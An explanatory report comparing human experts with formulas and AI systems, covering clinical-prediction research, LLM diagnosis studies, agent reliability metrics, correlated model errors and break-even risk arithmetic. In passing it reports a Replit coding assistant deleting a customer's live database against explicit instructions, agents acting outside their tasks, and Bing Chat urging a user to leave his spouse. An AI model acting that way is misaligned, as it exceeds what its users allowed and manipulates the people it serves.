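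*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, drew on nearly 100 studies, with almost the same result. In one of its examples, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a standard personality questionnaire. He compared their judgments with a rule that added three of the scores, subtracted two others, and classed a patient as psychotic if the result was 45 or more. The rule was right for 70% of the 861 patients. The clinicians averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%.

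*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the fullest comparison of experts' predictions with those of formulas, covering 136 studies of health and human behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The overall result varied little with the kind of task or the experts' experience.

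About half of the studies showed no clear winner, although the results are sometimes described as a decisive win for formulas. The expert machine in the running example, with 90 correct answers to the human's 70, has a much larger lead than the typical formula had. But even a tie is a practical reason to use the formula, because it costs almost nothing to use once built. The two bail studies described earlier are part of this line of research, and they also reached different conclusions.

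### Why such simple rules do well

Consistency explains much of the formulas' success. Suppose a clinician has a sensible way of weighing symptoms that would correlate 0.6 with the outcome if she applied it perfectly, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. Because she gets tired or is still thinking about the last patient, her actual judgments correlate only 0.8 with her own method. If these lapses are random, her judgments will correlate 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 with the outcome, so a formula that copied her method would do better than she does. Goldberg built such formulas for his 29 clinicians, and they generally outperformed the clinicians themselves.

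A formula can also weigh each fact by how well it has predicted outcomes in the past. Clinicians often can't learn this from experience, because they seldom find out whether their predictions were right. But in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), Dawes showed that formulas giving every factor the same weight often did nearly as well as carefully fitted ones, and still better than the experts. It was enough to pick relevant factors and know whether each one raised or lowered the predicted outcome. This suggests that the experts knew which factors mattered but were poor at combining them.

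Critics replied that the comparisons were unfair to clinicians. The psychologist Robert Holt, the best known of these critics, argued from 1958 onwards that researchers had often asked clinicians to predict things they never predicted in their work, using limited information they would not have chosen. A clinician who normally interviews a patient for an hour had to work from a sheet of test scores, which is the material a formula handles best.

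This is a fair objection to claims about clinicians in general. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl compared both sides on the same facts because that is the only way to find out which of them combines facts better. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the material included an interview. However, in most of the few studies that the clinicians won, they had information that the formula lacked, so some extra facts evidently do help.

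Meehl described the kind of fact that should help experts improve on a formula. A formula may give a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore it. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare. Experts have an advantage when they can recognise such facts reliably, though Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that people tend to see such exceptions where there are none.

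### A language model against physicians

One of the main limitations of Meehl's formulas was that someone first had to convert the patient's information into numbers. A large language model can read the notes as the nurse or doctor wrote them. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison so far and reports six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models. The emergency patients mentioned at the start of this report came from one of those experiments.

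*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the article, says the researchers drew those patients from a random sample of 80 people who had come to the emergency department during a two-week period and been admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The final analysis covers 76. For each patient, o1 and two experienced physicians read the same text from the record at three stages, and each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians, who had already established the final diagnosis from the whole record, including later visits, scored the lists without knowing whether o1 or a physician had written them. For most lists, they said they couldn't tell. A list succeeded if it contained the right diagnosis or something very close.

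| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51 patients) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission to the ward or intensive care | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

At triage, when little more than a nurse's note and the vital signs were available, o1 was ahead of the two physicians by 9 and 13 patients. By admission, its lead over the first physician had shrunk to two patients, less than the seven-patient gap between the two physicians. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages.

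The experiment compared the model with only two physicians, both specialists in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine. Every patient was ill enough to be in hospital, so the figures don't measure how often the model would suggest a serious illness in somebody who could safely have gone home. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They point out that emergency department decisions are mostly about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do at once, and that naming the disease is often secondary.

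The other five experiments used written or published cases, and the model's lead varied. On five cases about patient management, o1-preview, an early version of the model, had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using their usual resources. It also received full marks for how it set out its reasoning in 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. But it was not significantly better at listing the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which are dangerous to overlook. On six unpublished diagnostic cases, it scored 97% and the physicians 74%, though this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.055).

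The score of 89% against 34% has attracted the most attention and criticism. The blogger allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects that the marking scheme for those cases mostly adds points for sensible items and deducts none for useless ones. One question offered 19 points spread over 22 items, so a model that lists everything will outscore a doctor who orders only the three tests that matter. In another experiment, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful". allenlimd adds that most of the physicians' scores come from earlier studies with different graders.

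This criticism seems right about the 89%, which does not measure how well patients would fare. It applies less to the emergency experiment, where everyone could list at most five diagnoses and had the same graders. Another worry is that the model had seen published cases during its training. The researchers checked this on 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model's list included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of those published later, a difference that chance could easily explain.

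Brodeur and colleagues also caution that they tested only text, although doctors use what they see and hear, and that their cases came from internal and emergency medicine, so the results may not carry over to fields such as surgery. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, said in an interview with Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the models are very good at putting together information a physician has already gathered, or at collecting it by talking with a patient. He said they are bad at the rest of the investigation, such as examining the patient and phoning other people.

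### Real patients

Developers have replaced the o1 models several times since 2024. Studies with real patients take longer than releasing a new model, so the best evidence is about older systems. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5, a newer family of models than o1.

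One hundred patients typed their complaints to AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. A physician monitored the conversations for safety and never had to stop one. Ninety-eight of the patients then saw their doctor or nurse practitioner. Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up the final diagnoses in the patients' records. AMIE had listed the correct diagnosis first in 56% of cases and somewhere on its list in 90%. Evaluators who did not know the source rated AMIE's lists of diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians' lists, and its treatment plans about as appropriate and safe. They preferred the clinicians' plans only on practicality and cost.

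AMIE and the clinicians appear to have done equally well on diagnosis, and the clinicians appear to have done better on planning, but the two did not work under equal conditions. The clinicians could examine the patient, and they could also read AMIE's conversation and its list of possible diagnoses before the visit, though some did not. The way diagnoses were judged also favoured the clinicians. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it may have been little more than the clinician's own opinion. The clinic had screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints.

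Larger trials mostly test whether clinicians do better with help from a model. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya and found no significant reduction in treatment failures. This design can't show how well the model would have done alone.

### A task on which physicians made fewer errors

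*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians with two recent models at writing records for patients with acute poisoning. When a Chinese hospital admits such a patient, a senior physician writes a record that sums up the case, settles on a diagnosis and sets out the treatment. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp other doctors' earlier notes on 256 of these patients, and each model wrote its own version of the senior physician's record. Three emergency physicians then judged the physicians' and models' versions without knowing which was which.

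The physicians' records contained 1.38 errors on average, GPT-5.1's 2.31 and DeepSeek's 2.56. Most of the difference came from omitted facts, such as a change in vital signs or an important finding from an abdominal exam. The physicians left out 0.68 relevant facts per record and the models about 1.5. The models invented facts no more often than the physicians, who sometimes recorded drugs that nobody had given.

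DeepSeek made the most errors but received the highest overall score for quality, 24.14 out of 25, compared with 23.86 for the physicians and 23.30 for GPT-5.1. This was mainly due to its discussion of alternative diagnoses and prognosis. The physicians scored highest on the diagnosis itself. GPT-5.1 sometimes listed the right diagnosis as an alternative but put another first. The scoring that Brodeur and colleagues used in the emergency department would count this as a success.

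The evidence on harm is less clear than the article suggests. The evaluators found a potential for permanent harm or worse in 2 of the physicians' records, 5 of GPT-5.1's and 8 of DeepSeek's. Zhu and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the same test on those counts gives about 0.16. They also report no significant difference in the average harm score, although their published averages and spreads imply a clear one in the physicians' favour. The physicians probably did write the safer records, but the statistics need checking before anyone relies on them. The lead in the number of errors is too large for these statistical problems to reverse.

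The models were at a disadvantage here because they worked only from other people's notes, while the senior physician had been on the ward. The scoring may also have disadvantaged the physicians, because the evaluators used the earlier notes as their reference and could have mistaken the senior physician's new observations for fabrications.

### Which tasks favour which side

These studies differ too much to support a firm rule, but some patterns recur. Machines tend to do well when the relevant facts are already written down and the task is to combine them, whether the machine is a formula that adds up five test scores or a language model that reads a triage note. They also do well at suggesting possibilities. This is most useful when information is scarce, which may be why o1's lead was greatest at triage and, against the better physician, had nearly disappeared by admission. The older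 formulas also needed many past cases with known outcomes, because without them nobody could have found out which factors mattered.

Humans tend to do better when the task includes finding the facts, by examining a patient or asking questions that aren't on a form. They were also better at committing to one diagnosis, keeping the important details in a record, and proposing a plan that a particular patient could follow and afford. Some of these advantages may not last, because developers can train models to read images or write shorter lists, and GPT-5.1's successors may not share its weaknesses.

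People's advantage in finding facts matters even where the machine diagnoses better, because the machine often depends on the facts they find. In the emergency experiment, o1 worked from notes that nurses and doctors had written after seeing the patient. A hospital that let the machine make the diagnosis would still need people to see patients and write those notes, and its error rate would depend on how well they did so.

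## How do machine failures differ from human ones?

A human expert and a machine can have the same error rate but fail on different cases and with different amounts of warning. A physician who reads difficult ECGs well will almost certainly read easy ones well, and will probably give the same reading if a colleague words the question differently. People depend on such expectations whenever they judge an expert from a few examples, but the expectations are much less reliable for machines.

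### Unpredictable outputs and unpredictable failures

As with Watson, answers nobody can foresee may be part of a machine's value, and only the unforeseen failures are a problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be little use if it produced the same ideas every time.

Programs with predictable outputs can still have such failures. A program that only fills in a fixed template may print a dangerous dose the first time someone enters a patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms.

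### Reliability and accuracy

Most tests of AI systems measure only how often a system succeeds, but Rabanser and colleagues also measured how it fails. They studied agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. They built the agents from 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The second, τ-bench, simulates airline customers who want to change a booking or get a refund. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found mistakes in the other 24.

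Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They scored the results on twelve metrics in four groups, which they took from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What its metrics measure | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same | Outcomes varied between runs; agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
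| Robustness (3) | Whether accuracy survives tool faults, new data formats and reworded instructions | Faults and formats did little damage; the effect of rewording varied widely between models |
| Predictability (3) | Whether confidence matches accuracy overall, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score combining the two | The match improved noticeably; the separation improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
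| Safety (2) | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the commonest violation |

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

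The size of this gap depends on choices other researchers might make differently. The overall score is a plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, so giving more weight to calibration, which did improve, would show faster progress. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average so that it wouldn't hide rare but severe violations. They tried only one agent design per benchmark and used a language model to judge safety violations. Booking flights is also very different from reading an ECG, so the figures don't carry over to medical programs. The results do show that a developer can make a system more accurate without making it much more reliable, and a hospital that sees only the accuracy figure can't tell whether this has happened.

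### Different results from the same task

A language model produces text by calculating a probability for each possible next word and then usually choosing partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever they could, which removes this randomness, but the results still varied. One reason is that computers round their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two words are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. For an agent, one different word can mean a different web search, and every later step then builds on different results.

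New York City's official chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Some researchers argue that a consistency test would have revealed beforehand that it gave different answers to people asking the same question.

Their measure of outcome consistency is

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. If it succeeds in 5 of 10 runs, p is 0.5 and the task scores 0, the lowest possible score. If it succeeds in 9 of 10, the score is (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. A task that the agent solves every time scores 1, and so does one that it fails every time, because the formula measures only whether the outcome repeats. Another way to read the 0.64 is through the chance that two runs have the same outcome, which is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives the score. Five runs per task make agents look slightly too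 consistent, since even one that succeeded purely by coin toss would score 0.2 on average.

Two machines that are both right in 90 of 100 cases can score differently on this measure. Suppose the first always fails on the same ten cases, while the second has a one-in-ten chance of failing on each case. The first scores 1 and the second 0.64. Rabanser and colleagues prefer the first because engineers can find the ten cases, study them and put safeguards around them.

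But the second machine has an advantage too, because users can run it again. If its errors on a yes-or-no question are independent from one run to the next, taking the majority answer of three runs reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Rerunning the first machine doesn't help, because it gives the wrong answer for the same ten patients every time.

Running a machine again does not fix its error when the machine acts instead of advising. A coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions forbidding it, and two better runs afterwards would not have undone the deletion. In 2026, developers and outside evaluators also reported agents acting outside their assigned tasks.

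### Irrelevant changes and new conditions

A model learns from the wording of its examples as well as their meaning, so two requests that mean the same thing to a person can lead it to different answers. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model rewrite benchmark tasks as people might type them, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. Most of the newest models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers think this is because the two benchmarks' tasks allow different amounts of freedom. An airline request permits only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, while on the open web a similar misreading can start the agent on a completely different search. The same agents recovered well from tool failures and timeouts, which most people would expect to be harder to handle.

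Systems can also fail when they are used in conditions that people didn't test. Shortly after Microsoft launched Bing Chat in 2023, users found that long conversations could make it hostile. In one, it tried to persuade a user that he was unhappily married and should leave his spouse. The model generates each reply from text that includes its own earlier replies, so a small deviation can grow. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

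*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which researchers had models run a simple simulated business for a long time. Every model had some runs that went off course and never recovered. The experiment dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) links the human advantage in such situations to metacognition, the habit of monitoring and correcting one's own performance. A person who is worse at each step may still finish the job because they notice that something has gone wrong.

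A change in the world can cause an AI system to fail even if its model stays the same. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, imagine a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it. None of the parts appears to have failed on its own, so testing each part separately could miss the problem.

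### Confident errors

Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers up to 90 days after buying his ticket, even if he had already flown. The airline's policy ruled this out. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Pan and colleagues cite a Deloitte report for the Australian government that contained references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court.

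One cause of such errors is the way developers train and test models. If a test gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Margondai and colleagues cite researchers who argue that this rewards confident guessing. The guess is as fluent as a well-supported answer, so readers can't tell the two apart by style.

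Better calibration solves only part of this problem, since a machine that is right in 90 of 100 cases can be perfectly calibrated by reporting 90% confidence every time. To help users find its errors, it must also report higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. They measured this by pairing successes with failures and counting how often the success had the higher confidence. Assigning confidence at random would score 50%.

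On GAIA, most models' confidence helped modestly in deciding which answers to accept. On τ-bench, it was mostly no better than chance, and only two Claude models did somewhat better. Each agent rated its own confidence after finishing, which is the method available to ordinary users. Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations might get more informative estimates.

Margondai and colleagues report that models tend to state 80% to 100% confidence whatever their accuracy, and that human experts usually know the limits of their competence better. The claim about models is becoming dated, since calibration has improved and one recent model, Claude Opus 4.7, was consistently underconfident on GAIA. The claim about human experts is plausible, but it should be tested by comparing people and current models on the same cases.

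### Failures on tasks that people find easy

Researchers call the uneven boundary between what AI systems can and can't do the "jagged frontier". Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, although AI systems beat experts on graduate-level science questions. People fold laundry easily because they have bodies and years of practice, which a model doesn't get from training on text. Which tasks are hard for a machine depends on its training data and design, so there is no reason to expect them to be the same tasks people find hard.

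The mismatch matters because people use a machine's successes to predict where else it will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) illustrates the danger with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic, while the other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who sees the second model solve advanced problems will probably trust it with all of mathematics. The second model may then make more errors in use than the first, even though it can answer every question the first can.

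In one study, researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and then asked again about the first. They collected 18,972 pairs of estimates. In one case, people who saw the model Llama-2 work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do simple arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong.

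Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight models. GPT-4 had the best match when people needed only 50% confidence to use a model. When they needed 99% confidence, it had the worst, behind much smaller models, but the gap was tiny: GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392. The study also used a statistical model in place of real users, and all eight models are now old. It is therefore better evidence of how people generalise than of which models mislead them most.

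Other research points to the same habit. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises work by Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that people judge how difficult a task is for a language model by how difficult it is for humans. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI system that is good at one thing to be good at others, and still expect this after seeing evidence against it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people carry expectations from one task to the next instead of judging each separately. A physician who has seen a program read a hundred ECGs well might therefore trust it too readily with a chest X-ray.

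It is less clear how people react when they see a machine fail at something easy. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated a system meant to spot people near railway tracks. Missing someone who was barely visible lowered its rating by about 30 points, and missing someone in plain view lowered it by about 12 points more.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how much people would pay to use an AI tool after seeing it make errors. They showed 577 Americans the tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three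 and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain.

The two results are compatible, since people may find an error embarrassing without using the tool less. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a machine with unusual weaknesses if they can see clearly where those weaknesses are. A calculator works very differently from a human mathematician, but people know what it can do. People can easily learn from ten examples that a model fails on simple diagrams, but most real failures of language models don't follow such a simple pattern.

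### The same mistake in many machines

Two copies of a program contain the same faults. If a machine and a second opinion are each wrong in 10% of cases, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases. If the second opinion comes from another copy that fails on the same cases, both will be wrong in 10%. Models from different companies also share many errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how hundreds of models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one set, with 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same option a third of the time if they picked at random. They chose the same one 60% of the time. On another set, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Two models from different companies, with no publicly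 known connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

In a simulation, 20 employers each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of this overlap is legitimate, because an unsuitable applicant should do badly everywhere. But an applicant whom the models misjudge for a shared reason can't solve the problem by applying elsewhere.

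Comparing models in pairs doesn't show how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models answer four questions, each model gets two wrong, and each pair has one wrong question in common. If that question is the same for every pair, all three models fail on it, but if it is different for each pair, at least one model is right on each question. Chen (2026) therefore counted joint failures directly in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17 (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have solved those 17. A statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail on only about 2%.

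The rate is based on only 17 problems, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. Shared "errors" can also be mistakes in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same wrong answer, but in six of them the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. The study describes such flaws as exceptional, but a few of them among Chen's 17 problems would noticeably reduce the excess. Patterns in errors can also mislead. In Ali's *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), the strongest pattern across 24 models, apart from differences in overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model.

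*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. It suggests that the models learned from much of the same text and went through similar training. But human forecasters' errors would also correlate, because an event that surprises one sensible forecaster usually surprises the others too. Without a human comparison, we can't tell how much of the correlation is specific to machines.

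*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined faulty programs that different models had written for the same problems. Programs that failed in different ways often had the same underlying fault, an "illusion of diversity". But four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran too slowly, and the strongest models wrote none. Better models can therefore avoid some common faults, even if their remaining errors are more alike.

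### Are expected failures better than rare surprises?

Rabanser and colleagues state that a system that fails in expected ways is better than one that fails rarely but unpredictably. In an appendix they say only that this is often true, which is easier to defend.

Suppose machine A fails on 20 of every 100 ECGs, all from patients with pacemakers, while machine B fails on 10 that nobody can identify in advance. A hospital using A can give the pacemaker cases to its physicians. If the physicians read 70% of those cases correctly, the hospital makes 6 errors per 100 ECGs with A, compared with 10 with B. By the same arithmetic, A could fail on up to 33 identifiable cases in every 100 and still lead to fewer errors than B.

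The result changes if B fails on only 2 cases in 100, because 2 errors are better than 6 when all errors do equal harm. It also changes if no physician is available to take the pacemaker cases, because knowing where a machine will fail helps only if someone can act on it. The safety rules that Rabanser and colleagues cite in support call for failures to be rare as well as predictable. Aviation regulators want engineers to understand how an aircraft can fail, but they also aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A would again be favoured if B's unforeseen failures did much more harm than ordinary errors.

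### Humans fail without warning too

An experienced driver can fall asleep at the wheel, and a physician with an excellent record can overlook an obvious fracture at the end of a night shift. Nobody could have predicted either mistake from the person's record. Human experts are also inconsistent, as the insurance underwriters and judges described earlier show. We tend to find these failures less alarming because we understand tiredness and distraction from our own experience, but this familiarity doesn't make a particular failure any easier to foresee.

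Human experts also share errors, because they learn from the same textbooks and teachers and follow the same professional fashions. Until the early 1990s, doctors in many countries advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, a position that researchers later linked to a higher risk of sudden infant death. A second doctor trained at that time would often have given the same advice. But shared human errors usually spread more slowly than a software update and leave individual doctors more room to disagree.

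Once someone discovers a fault, it is easier to diagnose and correct in a machine than in a person. Engineers can run the same case thousands of times, change one detail at a time, and test a correction before installing it in every copy. Nobody can rerun a tired physician's night shift to find out what went wrong, and correcting a profession's mistaken belief can take many years.

The advantage is smaller when a fault appears in only some runs, because engineers may struggle to reproduce it. A correction can also cause new errors. Pan and colleagues treat every change to a model, its instructions or its tools as a repair that requires retesting whatever it affects. After an update, the 90% record that persuaded a hospital to buy a machine may no longer describe its performance accurately.

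## How much should unpredictability count against a better average record?

The simplest approach is to treat an unforeseen failure like any other error and weigh it by how often it happens and how much harm it does. In the running example, the human's errors do an average of 0.3 units of harm per case and the machine's do 0.1. Unforeseen failures make the machine the worse choice only if they add more than 0.2 units per case on average.

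### The break-even rate

Suppose an unforeseen failure does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary errors, as it might if a program erased a hospital's patient records while handling a single case. Over 5,000 cases, the human would make 1,500 ordinary errors and the machine about 500. If the machine also had one such failure in those cases, it would do about as much harm as the human. The machine is therefore better as long as such failures occur in fewer than 1 in 5,000 cases.

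Human experts cause disasters too, so only the machine's additional ones count against it. The machine is better when

machine's disaster rate − human's disaster rate < (human's error rate − machine's error rate) × cost of an ordinary error ÷ cost of a disaster

For example, if humans cause the same kind of disaster in 1 case in 20,000, the machine can cause it in up to 1 in 4,000 and still be the better choice.

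The result depends heavily on how far ahead the machine is. In the diagnosis study described earlier, o1 led the better of the two physicians by less than three percentage points once patients had been admitted. With a lead that small, the machine's disasters have to be about a tenth as common as in the running example.

| Cost of a disaster, in ordinary errors | Break-even rate if the machine gets 90% right and the human 70% | Break-even rate if the machine gets 90% right and the human 88% |
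|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 |
| 100 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 50 million |

Unpredictability affects two of the numbers in the formula, although no term measures it directly. The first is the harm done by a disaster, which may be greater than that of a familiar failure of the same kind because nobody has prepared for it. The second is the disaster rate, which is harder to estimate. A hospital that has allowed for both effects and then penalizes the machine again for being unpredictable has counted the same thing twice.

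Sometimes a third option is to make no decision. Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017) gives a simple economic model in which an algorithm is worth using if its odds of being right exceed the penalty for an error divided by the reward for a correct decision. The machine in the running example has odds of 9 to 1, so it is worth using if the penalty is less than nine times the reward. The human has odds of 7 to 3, so the limit is about 2.3 times the reward. If the penalty is five times the reward, the machine is worth using, but making no decision is better than leaving it to the human.

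The model also shows why a calculation made for a small trial may not hold later. As an organisation automates more decisions, its algorithm has to handle stranger cases and people have more reason to game it, so its accuracy may fall. The penalty for an error may rise as the organisation becomes prominent, or fall as users get used to mistakes. A hospital that worked out a break-even rate for one ward would need to recalculate it before using the machine everywhere.

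### Cost per error and predictability

Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, proposed a Decision Automation Map. According to the NYU Center for Data Science, it plots each task by how predictable it is and how serious an error would be. Predictability runs from "random" to "sure thing" and indicates how often things go wrong. The centre summarises the idea as "A higher cost per error requires a higher level of predictability for automation." Long-term trading is at the random end. Driverless cars are near the other end, but a crash does so much harm that the decision to automate remains difficult. Software that quizzes young children at their own level is an easier case because its mistakes do little harm.

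Dhar later turned the map into a "trust heatmap" in his book *Thinking with Machines*. The reasoning behind it, according to the newsletter Acronym, is that people who trust an algorithm have decided either that its errors are rare enough that their consequences are tolerable, or that they do little enough harm that a higher error rate is acceptable.

The break-even formula supports the general idea, because a disaster that does ten times as much harm has to be ten times rarer. But these accounts of the map leave out the person who would decide if the machine did not. If every error in the running example did 10 units of harm instead of 1, whether the person or the machine made it, using the machine would prevent 2 units of harm per case instead of 0.2. The higher stakes would therefore strengthen the case for using it. High stakes count against the more accurate decider only if its errors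 do more harm than the other's, or if it is possible to make no decision.

Predictability in Dhar's sense also measures how often errors occur, not whether anyone could have foreseen them. The map is useful for deciding which tasks to automate first, but it isn't enough to choose between a particular machine and a particular expert.

### When many errors come at once

Averages also don't show the effect of correlated failures. If physicians misread an average of 300 in every 1,000 ECGs and their errors are independent, they will misread close to 300 in almost every batch of 1,000. A program's error count may vary much more between batches because its failures can be correlated.

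Correlation measures how strongly the errors are linked. It is 0 if an error on one case tells us nothing about the other cases, and 1 if the machine always gets all of them right or all of them wrong. If every pair of cases has the same correlation, then

variance of the number of errors = n × e × (1 − e) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

where n is the number of cases, e is the error rate and ρ is the correlation. The part before the square brackets is the variance that independent errors would have. The part inside adds the effect of each case's correlation with the n − 1 others. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which indicates how far a batch typically falls from the average.

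With a correlation of zero, the humans' error count has a variance of 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 210 and a standard deviation of about 14. If the machine's errors have a correlation of 0.05, its error count has a variance of 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 50.95, or about 4,586, and a standard deviation of about 68, compared with about 9 if its errors were independent.

A correlation of 0.05 has a large effect across the batch because it connects each case with 999 others. The connection between any two cases is slight. If we learn that the machine got one wrong, the chance that it also got the other wrong rises only from 10% to 14.5%. Yet as the number of cases grows, the humans' error rate settles closer to 30%, while the machine's continues to vary by nearly 7 percentage points.

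If every error does the same amount of harm, it doesn't matter how unevenly the machine's errors are spread across batches, and an average of 100 errors per batch is better than an average of 300. The spread matters if the four-hundredth error in a batch does more harm than the hundredth. This can happen when an organisation can absorb only a limited amount of harm, or when a loss is irreversible. For example, a small insurer that goes bankrupt in one bad year never collects the savings from later good years.

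Suppose a hospital can find and re-treat up to 350 misdiagnosed patients per batch, and any beyond that number get no second chance. In the beta-binomial model, a standard description of correlated errors in which the error rate varies from batch to batch, the machine exceeds this limit in about 1 batch in 250, compared with fewer than 1 in 3,000 for humans who err independently. But on average, only about 0.16 of the machine's patients per batch fall beyond the limit, and the machine avoids 200 ordinary errors per batch. The hospital should therefore prefer the humans only if each patient beyond the limit adds a loss equal to that of about 1,300 ordinary errors or more.

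However, a machine with exactly the same average, correlation and standard deviation can be much more dangerous. Suppose it has a 1 in 181 chance of getting every case in a batch wrong, and an error rate of 9.5% the rest of the time. An average of 3.6 patients per batch then fall beyond the limit, and the humans become the better choice once each of those patients adds an extra loss of about 56 units. To judge the risk, the hospital therefore has to know whether the machine can fail completely, which it can't tell from the standard deviation.

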